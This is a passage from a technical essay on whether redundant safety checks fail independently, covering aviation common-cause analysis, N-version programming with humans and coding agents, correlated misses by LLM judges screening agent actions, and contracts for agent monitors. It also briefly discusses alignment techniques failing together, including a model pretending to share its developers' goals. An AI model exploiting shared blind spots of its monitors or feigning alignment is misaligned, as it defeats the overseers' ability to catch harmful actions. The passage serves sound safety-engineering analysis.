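The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both processes. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose each function is 0.5 on a tenth of inputs and 0 elsewhere, as before. If both processes find the same tenth difficult, the probability of joint failure is 0.025. If the difficult tenths do not overlap, the programs never fail together, which is better than independence. The failures are independent when exactly a tenth of the inputs that are difficult for one process are difficult for the other.

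This is the mathematical case for forcing teams to work differently, for instance by prescribing different programming languages or test methods. It is less clear how much this helps in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that case as rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. If one process is worse than the other, two programs from the better process can also be safer than one from each, even if the mixed pair has fewer weaknesses in common.

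The model does make the payment company's question more precise. The company needs to know whether the wrong payments that the written rules miss are also the ones a language model tends to accept. Both might well accept an invoice from a real supplier with the right format, a normal amount and an altered bank account number.

### How aviation looks for shared causes

Aircraft designers depend heavily on independence because they meet the airliner target of one in a billion by combining redundant systems through AND gates in their fault trees. To support the assumption of independence, engineers carry out a common-cause analysis, a separate search for anything that could make several systems fail at once.

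One way aircraft engineers check independence is zonal safety analysis, in which they go through the aircraft one compartment at a time and check whether a leak, an overheated wire or a loose part there could disable systems that the design treats as separate. In a particular risks analysis, they start with an event such as a bird strike or a bursting turbine and work out everything it could damage. In a common mode analysis, they compare redundant components and look for shared software, shared manufacturing errors or parts from the same bad batch.

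An accident in July 1989 shows why safety analysts look at compartments as well as circuit diagrams. An engine fan disk on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight. Fragments cut the lines of two hydraulic systems, and the forces from the engine failure broke the line of the third. The crew lost all hydraulic power to the flight controls, and more than 100 people died in the crash at Sioux City. The three systems were physically separate, but their lines ran close together. A fault tree with one basic event for each system would have multiplied three small probabilities and given a negligible probability of losing all three.

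FAA rules combine probability targets with a no-single-failure requirement. The agency's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), replaced a 1988 version and has separate sections on single failures and common causes. The two are closely related, because a common cause is a single failure that can wrongly appear as several in a fault tree. The guidance follows an FAA rule issued in the same month, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardised the assessment criteria.

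The payment company could search its own system in much the same way. Suppose one program turns scanned invoices into text for all the other components. If it reads 1,000 as 7,000, the first model proposes the wrong amount, and both checkers approve the proposal because they compare it with the same wrong text. The minimal cut set {M, R, C} appears to require three separate failures, but here one misread digit causes all three.

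A search that finds no common cause of failure does not establish independence. Littlewood and colleagues considered nuclear protection systems in which one channel may monitor temperature and the other pressure. They concluded that it would be unrealistic for an assessor who finds no shared software or other direct common cause to treat the remaining failures as independent. The same plant conditions can be hard for both teams to design for, or can overload both computers. Inspecting the hardware will not reveal these difficulties, because they have no physical location in the plant.

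### The cost of checking by test

The other approach is to run the components together and count how often they fail at the same time. If the probability of a joint failure is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so testers who see no joint failures in n trials can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n.

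To show that each of two components fails in at most 1 of 100 trials, testers need about 300 failure-free trials of each. If the failures are independent, those 600 trials also support a joint failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. Without independence, the testers have to run both components on the same 30,000 inputs and never see both fail. Testing the two components as a single system would take just as many trials. Testing for independence therefore takes at least as many trials as assuming independence would have saved.

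These numbers are also minimums. A pair whose true joint failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a joint failure, so a pair must be considerably better than the claim to be likely to pass. Higher confidence requires more testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 per cent confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 failure-free demands. Engineers carried out such testing for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

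The payment company can reduce the work a little because it already knows how often the first model proposes a wrong payment. It only has to show that the two checkers together miss at most 1 in 100 of those proposals. To do that, it needs to test about 300 wrong proposals and find that none gets past both checkers. The first model makes a wrong proposal only once in 100 runs, so collecting 300 would take about 30,000 runs. The testers could write the wrong proposals themselves and finish in a few days, but the result would hold for the real system only if the mistakes they invented were as hard to spot as the model's.

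At the reliability levels of aviation, joint testing is as impractical as testing the whole system, and running many copies in parallel does not help enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that with 10,000 copies on test, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours, the first failure would take an expected 114 years. They conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. The difficulty is much smaller for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly. By their calculation, a system that receives one input a month in use, but is tested at ten inputs a second, would need only 16 days of testing.

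The usual way to check independence is to run all the programs on the same inputs and compare the number of coinciding failures with the number that each program's failure rate would predict if failures were independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) reports this comparison for programs written by people, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports it for programs written by AI. The method works best when failures are fairly common. If two independent programs each fail on one in 1,000 inputs, one coinciding failure would be expected in a million inputs, so a tester who sees two learns very little about whether the failures are independent.

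Tests in which two components each fail fairly often but never together seem to show that the dependence between them is weak, but how much an assessor can gain from such a record depends heavily on the assessor's prior belief. Littlewood and colleagues examined this using Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor states a prior and updates it with the data. With one mathematically convenient prior, the assessor can claim no more than someone who recorded only the joint failures. Littlewood and colleagues accept that diversity makes systems more reliable, but write that knowing it is present "brings no quantifiable advantage during assessment" without extensive testing of the whole system.

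Assuming independence therefore saves work only if the design gives a reason for it. Hardware designs often do. Eckhardt and Lee note that hardware designers could assume independence because they attributed most failures to separate processes of physical wear and few to shared design faults. For software, one alternative is to argue that a very simple backup may contain no faults, which does not require two sets of failures to be independent.

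In Littlewood and Miller's formula, the covariance is zero if either difficulty function is constant, so the two checks fail independently if one of them is equally likely to miss every wrong payment. Suppose the company replaces the rule checker with a human auditor who reviews nine in ten proposals, picked by a random number generator, and never overlooks a mistake in them. The auditor would miss one in ten wrong payments, however convincing they look, and the company could multiply the two miss rates without 30,000 joint runs. But if the auditor sometimes overlooks a mistake, the argument covers only the payments the auditor never saw, because an invoice that deceives the second model may deceive the auditor too.

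## Whether AI components fail independently

A random number generator can make one check fail independently of another, but a language model's mistakes do not arise that way. Engineers therefore have to measure whether learned components fail independently, and the usual method comes from a 1980s experiment with human programmers.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without consulting one another. The program, a simple missile defence system, tests a set of radar points against 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program because a single set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs and counted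 a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and all but four gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

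Every common fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so shared teachers do not explain the result. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed on every input where the second did. Very different failure rates are therefore not evidence that two components have different weaknesses.

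Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If so, an acceptance test makes the surviving programs better but also more alike. Some proponents of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper concluded only that redundant programs may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, though they might still be worth having.

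### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct programs. Each of 23 models attempted the task in three programming languages, making 69 attempts. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on the million random inputs.

More than half of the 48 programs never failed, but the failures that did occur were far from independent. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the dependence, because one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for roughly three quarters of the expected 115. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, at least two failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about five expected.

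Using agents from different suppliers did not make their failures independent. Among the programs that failed at least once, 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes wrongly reported that the points did not fit. The geometry is easy to get wrong even though the specification is clear here.

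Elsewhere, Ron and colleagues blame the specification, which leaves open which of two methods a program should use to measure an angle. The methods are mathematically equivalent, but programs compare numbers with limited precision, so the two can give different answers close to a threshold. When they did, a program that used a different method from the reference program was counted as wrong. Knight and Leveson had found a similar fault, in which four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. Knight and Leveson attributed it to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and denied that any common fault came from an ambiguity in the specification.

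Rewriting an ambiguous sentence in a specification can keep every future programmer, human or AI, from misreading it the same way. Rewriting will not help much if the specification is already clear and the task is hard.

Ron and colleagues also tested whether voting helps. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a group as failing whenever at least two of its members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that multi-version programming with coding agents is useful.

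These numbers are less impressive than they look. A group with two flawless members cannot fail, and 27 of the 48 programs were flawless, which accounts for 10,296 of the 11,844 groups. Without the one program that failed 10,469 times, the average for single programs would be about 173, so most of the drop to 131 comes from outvoting that program. Voting made the programs about three times as reliable overall. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million inputs, which would have made voting more than a thousand times as reliable as a single program.

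### Other programming problems

One specification from the 1980s might be unrepresentative. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three prompt styles. Contest problems have precise statements and a single correct behaviour, so ambiguity probably explains little of the dependence between failures in this experiment.

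Nogueira and colleagues discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests, then formed groups of three or five from the rest. A group solved a problem if a majority of its members passed each of the remaining tests. Single programs solved 88 per cent of the problems on average, groups of three solved 90 per cent and groups of five solved 91 per cent.

To judge these gains, they calculated how much voting would have gained if the programs had failed independently. The actual gain was 0.43 of the calculated gain for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. With independent failures, groups of five would have solved roughly 95 per cent of the problems.

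Mixing models helped most. Groups of five drawn from a single model achieved 0.24 of the possible gain, compared with 0.44 for groups drawn from different models. Mixing programming languages helped less, and varying the prompt made hardly any difference. The best pair of models reached 0.69 in groups of five, so choosing models carefully can recover much of the gain lost to dependent failures.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that differences between failures could be superficial. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall properties of a grid, such as its dimensions, and ignoring how its values were arranged. Two such programs could look independent on one set of tests and fail together on another.

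The figures of 0.43 and 0.44 do not show why the programs failed together. The calculation of the possible gain assumes that all tests for a problem are equally difficult, so the shortfall includes the effect of difficult tests as well as any habits the models share. The twelve models also did not include the largest ones available.

### Checks on the actions of agents

The payment company's checkers judge whether somebody else's proposal is acceptable, rather than writing programs themselves. Yang measured how components with this job fail together, using a test set of 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, of which 560 were labeled as actions to block. Yang compared a rule layer, which is a conventional program that searches an action's text for particular patterns, with four language models acting as judges.

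The table shows two of the pairs. For each, the expected rate is the product of the separate miss rates.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge stopped only about half of the harmful actions that the first one missed. The rule layer alone missed a larger share than either judge alone, but one judge and the rule layer together missed only a quarter as many as the two judges together.

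To compare such results across pairs, Yang converts each into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent checks that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each had the geometric mean of the actual checks' miss rates. For two checks, that mean is the square root of the product of their rates. In the first row of the table, the mean is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is about 0.05. Because 0.105 to the power 1.32 is about 0.05, the two judges count as 1.32 layers, while two independent judges would count as two. Two checks count as one layer if they miss exactly the same cases, and as slightly more if one misses every case the other does, plus some others.

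By this measure, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four together were worth less than two. The rule layer with one judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. These figures count a case as missed if a check referred it to a human for review. One judge did this often, so its miss rate was 9.8 per cent when referrals counted as misses and 1.4 per cent when they counted as catches.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were worth only 1.26 layers. This agrees with evidence from other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which models from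 Google and the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

A check's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it improved the combined system. Yang added rules for cloud computing to the rule layer, which cut that layer's miss rate by a fifth. But the three-judge panels had already caught every harmful action that the new rules caught, so the combined system did not improve.

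These results are encouraging for the payment company, which uses a rule checker and a language model. If it replaced the rule checker with another language model that also missed one in ten wrong payments, and the two models together gave only as much protection as 1.32 independent layers, the probability of the hazard would rise from 1.1 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000.

### What the rule layer's result does not establish

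The company still cannot simply multiply its two miss rates. The rule layer and the judge in the table missed seven cases together, which is consistent with a true joint miss rate of about 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. Yang set in advance a criterion for establishing independence, and the rule layer's pairs did not meet it. Most of those pairs could not have met it even if their failures had been perfectly independent, because the test set was too small.

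On a collection of risky programs from another research team, every check missed most cases, and the failures of pairs that included the rule layer were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Independence alone also does not make a check useful. The rule layer missed 53 per cent of the actions it should have blocked in a collection it was not designed for.

It is unclear why the judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any judge to assess, or the judges may work in similar ways and so miss the same things. Difficulty alone could cause joint failures, as it does in Eckhardt and Lee's model. To test the two explanations, Yang rated the difficulty of each case by how many of the other checks got it wrong, then measured how often two judges failed together on cases of similar difficulty. Difficulty explained between 32 and 62 per cent of the additional joint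 failures, depending on which checks were used to rate it and whether a referral to a human counted as a miss. Yang concludes that the data cannot settle the question, and that the unexplained part is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

The cause of joint misses doesn't change their rate on the tested cases, but it matters to an engineer who wants to improve the system. If certain cases are inherently hard, the company could send those to a human. If language models share a weakness, the company would do better to add a different kind of checker.

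Yang's figures all come from fixed sets of test cases, which nobody adapted to the checks. If someone chooses inputs to get past the checks, the measured joint miss rates no longer predict how often the checks will fail together, and multiplying their separate miss rates is not justified either.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

If models made fewer mistakes as they improved, their joint failure rate would fall, but the remaining mistakes could still coincide more often than they would if the models failed independently.

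Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for a trend across 130 language models. They measured how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would produce by chance. This correction is needed because accurate models agree often even if their mistakes have nothing in common. If two independent models are each right on 90 per cent of questions, they are both right on 81 per cent. The measure subtracts the chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest value it could have. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they agree completely. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

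In one study, researchers sorted models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity scores rose with accuracy on both multiple-choice benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also reports that pairs of more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong.

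In the programming experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, the stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. The two studies measured different things on different tasks, and neither used current models, so it is too early to conclude that errors generally become more alike as models improve. There is also no good reason to expect better models to fail independently unless they are designed to.

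Similarity matters most when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. This leniency is a different problem from two judges missing the same cases. The payment company could have this problem even with only one judge, because a language model also writes the proposals.

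Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests testing for independence by measuring how often a checker misses the flaws that a particular model produces, then dividing this by how often it misses flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 is consistent with independence. If the company's second model missed 10 per cent of errors that human testers had planted but 30 per cent of the first model's own errors, the ratio would be 3. A miss rate based only on the planted errors would make the system look three times as safe as it is. Ghanem predicts that models which write, defend and test software will tend to fail together if they have similar origins, but calls this a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured across all three roles.

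### Alignment techniques with common weaknesses

The same question arises for alignment techniques, the methods developers use to try to make a model itself safe. Several AI companies say they rely on multiple layers of protection because no single one is certain to work.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the risk of catastrophe depends on whether safety techniques fail independently. Suppose that ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and that any one of them is enough to prevent a catastrophe. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently and one in ten if they always fail together. Even a beta factor of 0.1, which represents much weaker dependence, would raise the probability from one in ten billion to about one in a hundred.

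Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. These conditions include sudden jumps in AI capabilities and a model learning early in its development to pretend to share its developers' goals. They concluded that three relatively cheap techniques share almost all of their potential failure conditions. These are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model on the answers of a weaker one. All three adjust a model in similar ways after its initial training and depend on somebody being able to judge its outputs.

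Other combinations look better, such as representation engineering and debate. Representation engineering, which identifies and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, is vulnerable to early deception but not to most of the other conditions. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The main weakness they share is that a model might behave well in training and then apply what it learned in dangerous ways elsewhere. Dung and Mai consider this a problem for six of the seven techniques.

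Dung and Mai argue from how the techniques work, not from measured failure rates, and describe their analysis as exploratory. A shared failure condition makes two techniques more likely to fail together, but it does not show how often they would. Two techniques that share none of the seven listed conditions may still not be independent. The analysis does give a good reason not to multiply the techniques' failure probabilities, and anyone who wants to multiply them should have to explain why the shared conditions do not matter.

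### Why use redundancy at all?

Backups can be useful without being independent. Yang's second judge caught about half of the harmful actions the first one missed, so using both about halves the number that get through. If any one check can block an action, adding another never lets more harmful actions through, as long as it does not change how the others behave. However, the extra check causes more false alarms and adds to running costs.

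Majority voting does not guarantee a result as good as the best member's, because several weak members can outvote a strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example with 15 models, in which the majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 per cent, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, no combination of models did better than the strongest model alone.

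Comparing a group with its average member can therefore make voting look better than it is. But comparing it with its best member assumes that the engineer knows which member is best. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the worst program passed the same 200 acceptance tests as the 27 flawless ones, then failed on 10,469 of a million inputs. No group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting gave good protection against choosing a bad program by accident, though it was far less reliable than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

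The safest course is to test dependent components together and treat their joint failure as one basic event in the fault tree. A company with two judges like those in Yang's table could enter "both judges miss a harmful action" with a probability based on the observed 5.2 per cent, and combine it with the rest of the tree without assuming that the judges fail independently. However, it would have to run the joint tests that assuming independence would have avoided, and it might have to repeat them whenever a supplier changes a model. One of Yang's judges missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions in one version and 95 in a newer one. Another judge was tested on 112 batches, and a different version from the one requested answered 50 of them.

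## Contracts between components

To keep a safety claim valid when components are updated, engineers can write an assume-guarantee contract for each component, stating what it needs from its surroundings and what it delivers when those needs are met. They can then prove that the contracts fit together.

Contracts suit industries that buy their parts from many suppliers. In *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) describe how car and aircraft makers bought entire subsystems and found errors only late, when they put the subsystems together. A contract settles in advance what each side is responsible for.

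### Assumptions, guarantees and refinement

Benveniste and colleagues treat a component as the set of runs it can produce, where a run is a complete history of the component's inputs and outputs. A contract (A, G) consists of two sets of runs. The assumption A contains the runs in which the surroundings behave as required, and the guarantee G contains those in which the component does what it promises. A component M satisfies the contract if

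M ∩ A ⊆ G,

which means that every run of M in which the assumption holds is also a run in which the guarantee holds.

A component has to meet its guarantee only when the contract's assumption holds. Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore give a contract three possible values. It is ACTIVE if the assumption and the guarantee both hold, FAIL if the assumption holds but the guarantee does not, and IDLE if the assumption does not hold. Only FAIL means that the component has violated the contract. This means any component satisfies a contract whose assumption can never hold, so an engineer has to rule out such contracts before relying on a proof.

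One contract refines another if any component that satisfies the first can safely replace one that satisfies the second. Cimatti and Tonetta, in *A Property-Based Proof System for Contract-Based Design*, give the exact condition: (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ∩ A ⊆ G. The replacement must work in every environment that the original's assumption allows, and in those environments it must guarantee at least as much.

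Suppose the payment company's rule checker assumes that amounts arrive as numbers in euros and guarantees that no payment over €10,000 passes. A checker that also accepts dollars and enforces a cap of €5,000 refines this contract. If it enforced the lower cap but needed amounts in whole euros, it would not refine the contract, because its assumption about inputs would be stricter. Cimatti and Tonetta point out that a single statement of the form "if A, then G" would hide this difference. A supplier could satisfy that statement by narrowing A, even though the supplier doesn't control what the other components send.

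### Composing two contracts

Call the model that proposes payments the planner. The planner and the checker have the following contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | S: every invoice states its currency | N: every proposal gives the amount as a number in euros |
| Checker | N: every proposal gives the amount as a number in euros | L: no payment over the cap passes |

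To combine two contracts, Benveniste and colleagues first rewrite each guarantee as "G, or the assumption failed". This does not change which components satisfy the contract. The combined contract is then

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂),

where ¬ means "all runs except these". The pair promises whatever both components promise. Its surroundings have to make both assumptions true, except in runs where a component has broken its own promise. Working components never produce those runs, so the surroundings need not prevent them.

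For the planner and the checker, A₁ ∩ A₂ is the set of runs in which S and N both hold. If S holds in a run and N does not, the planner has violated its guarantee, so the formula adds that run back. The result is S, together with some runs in which the checker has violated its guarantee. The combined contract does not need to assume N, because the planner guarantees it. It assumes only what the components do not guarantee each other, which here is that every invoice states its currency. If that holds, no payment over the cap passes.

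Numerical contracts combine in the same way. In an example from Graebener and colleagues, one component takes an input i between 0 and 2 and guarantees an output o with o + i ≤ 3. The next component assumes o ≤ 5 and guarantees an output o′ with o + 2o′ ≥ 6. Since i is at least 0, o is at most 3, so the second component's assumption always holds. Together, the two guarantees give 2o′ ≥ i + 3. The combined contract involves only i and o′, and its only assumption is that i lies between 0 and 2.

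### When the planner sends free text

A language model does not output amounts in euros by default. If the planner writes its proposals as ordinary prose, it can guarantee only that each proposal is text.

Cimatti and Tonetta's rule for checking a design has two parts. The components' guarantees must together imply the guarantee of the whole, and each component's assumption must follow from the assumption of the whole and the guarantees of the other components. The second part now fails because "every invoice states its currency" and "every proposal is text" do not imply that every proposal gives the amount as a number in euros.

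For example, the planner might write "12.000 euros", using the dot to separate thousands as many European countries do. The checker reads the dot as a decimal point and approves a payment of twelve euros. The payment service follows the European convention and sends twelve thousand. The planner's contract is ACTIVE because it did send text, and the checker's contract is IDLE because its assumption failed. Neither component violated its contract, but the system sent a payment over the cap. The mistake is in the contracts, and the failed proof would have exposed it before the system ran.

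The company can repair the proof by inserting a conventional program that rejects ambiguous proposals and converts the rest into numbers. This program guarantees N whatever the planner writes, but the repair covers only the cap. If the planner misreads a €1,000 invoice as €7,000, the proposal is still a valid number in euros and every contract holds, yet the company overpays.

Contracts for agents already exist in roughly this form. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write contracts for an agent's tool calls and compile each into a small state machine that checks a call before it runs. One example contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service sends bad data, the monitor reports a failed assumption, not a violation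 by the agent. On four benchmarks, the contracts were competitive with language-model judges and other safeguards, and each check was orders of magnitude faster. Xiao and colleagues check individual contracts and look for conflicts between them, but they call the work only a first step toward composition and refinement.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines the guarantees of modules placed around AI agents. Once two modules have been combined and checked, they can serve as a single module in a larger design. If a condition changes, such as a payment provider's access policy, engineers can find every contract whose proof uses it.

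### Components that rely on each other

So far the checker relies on the planner, and the planner relies only on the invoices. Suppose instead that the planner and checker rely on each other. The planner's contract guarantees well-formed proposals as long as the checker's replies are well-formed, and the checker's contract guarantees well-formed replies as long as the proposals are well-formed. The composition formula then shows only that both guarantees hold or neither does, because two components that both send malformed messages still satisfy their contracts.

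If each of two components guarantees a property on the condition that the other's property holds, the two properties may or may not hold when the components are combined. Abadi and Lamport (1995) show this in *Conjoining Specifications* with two variables, c and d, that start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other copies c into d. The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together they keep both variables at 0, so both properties hold. The first process also guarantees that c eventually becomes 1 if d eventually does, and the second again guarantees the reverse. But these two properties fail, because both variables stay at 0 forever.

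The difference is that "always 0" can fail only at a definite moment. The first process to break it would do so while the other's guarantee still held, which would violate its contract. A process that never reaches 1 does not violate "eventually 1" at any particular moment. Properties that can fail only at a definite moment are called safety properties, and circular reasoning is sound for them under one further condition.

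The condition is that a component must keep its promise one step longer than its surroundings keep theirs. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) states this precisely as a requirement that if the assumption holds for the first n states of a run, the guarantee must hold for the first n + 1. The proof is then by induction. Both promises hold in the first state, and if both hold up to any point, both also hold one state later. A plain "if A, then G" is too weak because a component could break its promise and be excused by its partner's later failure. The extra step also prevents both components from breaking their promises at the same instant, with each failure excusing the other.

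Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy with the first theorem of this kind. Induction over time remains a common way to justify circular rules. Another option is to break the circle by putting the components in a fixed order, though *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants*, a 2022 paper on computer networks, avoids the need for an order by writing time explicitly into the assumptions. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Stark proposed a rule for promises that something eventually happens, which forbids circular reasoning, and McMillan later introduced one that allows it.

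The payment company's hazard is a safety property because money leaves the account at a definite moment. "Every valid invoice eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, since there is no definite moment at which it fails. If the planner waits for the checker to confirm a supplier and the checker waits for a proposal before confirming anyone, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. Adding a deadline exposes the problem, because "the planner submits each invoice within 30 days" can fail at a definite moment. The planner would have to keep this promise until after the checker had missed its own deadline. A planner that only waits for the checker cannot do this, so the proof fails.

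The same distinction limits what a monitor can prevent. Xiao and colleagues' monitor can block a refund that exceeds the limit. But if a contract requires a follow-up action but sets no deadline, the monitor must leave the contract ACTIVE until the session ends, because the agent might still comply.

### Computing the weakest assumption

The first proof for the payment company worked because the checker assumed exactly what the planner guaranteed. One engineer can easily arrange this when writing both contracts. Rushby objects that designers of general-purpose components know nothing of each other's work, so a perfect match takes "good fortune or unusual prescience".

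One alternative, which Rushby attributes to Shankar, is to verify a component against ideal surroundings and show later that its actual partner refines them. The designer doesn't need to know the partner, but still has to guess a suitable ideal. Rushby prefers to calculate the weakest assumption, the least that a component's surroundings must do for a given property to hold. The system is always safe in surroundings that meet this assumption and can be unsafe in any others.

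The weakest assumption the checker needs is that whenever a payment exceeds the cap, the amount the checker reads also exceeds it. This is less strict than "amounts are numbers in euros", since it allows free text, foreign currencies and misreadings as long as they never make an excessive payment look permissible. A designer who used the stricter assumption would reject planners that were safe to use.

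Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate weakest assumptions for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers by the estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the network out and analyse only the controller and the aircraft's motion:

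1. They add an error state to the model, which it enters when the aircraft leaves the taxiway, and hide everything except the aircraft's actual and estimated positions.
2. They work backwards from the error state and mark every state from which the network could no longer prevent the error.
3. They merge states that the network's side of the interface cannot distinguish, and count a merged state as an error if any of its members is one.
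4. They delete the error state and every step that leads to it.

What remains is a small state machine that accepts exactly the behaviour of the network and camera that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway.

This gives the network's developers an exact requirement but doesn't show that the network meets it. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely enough. They propose a monitor that checks the network's outputs against the assumption while the aircraft is moving. The monitor may not have access to the aircraft's true position, since the network is there to estimate it. It then has to check the estimates alone, and it rejects some sequences that would have been harmless.

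### The self-checking pair

Early in a project there may be no finished component to analyse, but Rushby shows how to find the assumptions of a rough design. The example is a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. A distributor sends the same input to two identical processors, which perform the same calculation. A checker then compares the results, passing the result on if they agree and raising a fault flag if they differ.

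Rushby wanted to know when the pair can deliver a wrong result without raising the flag. He added an ideal processor that never fails, as a standard of correctness, and gave the design to a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours for one that violates a property. He started with no assumptions. Each time the model checker found a violation, he added the assumption that this kind of violation does not happen and ran the search again. It found four:

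- Both processors are faulty and produce the same wrong result.
- The distributor sends a wrong value to one processor, and a fault in the other processor makes it produce the same result from the correct value.
- The distributor sends two different wrong values, and the processors, though working correctly, happen to get the same result from both.
- The distributor sends the same wrong value to both processors.

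With all four excluded, the model checker proved the design correct.

The case of two different wrong values is easy to overlook because an analyst who tries out a design usually replaces the real calculation with something simple, such as adding 1 to the input. Different inputs then always give different results, so the problem doesn't appear. Rushby's model-checking analysis left the calculation unspecified, so it included cases where different inputs give the same result. The fault is plausible because the distributor may be just a solder joint, and if a bad joint weakens the voltage, one processor may read a 1 where the other reads a 0. A small change fixes this. Each processor passes its input to the checker along with its result, and the checker raises the flag if the inputs differ.

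Two of the other cases need two faults at once, which Rushby considers highly improbable. In the remaining case, both processors receive the same wrong value. This is unlikely to happen at random, but a design error could cause it.

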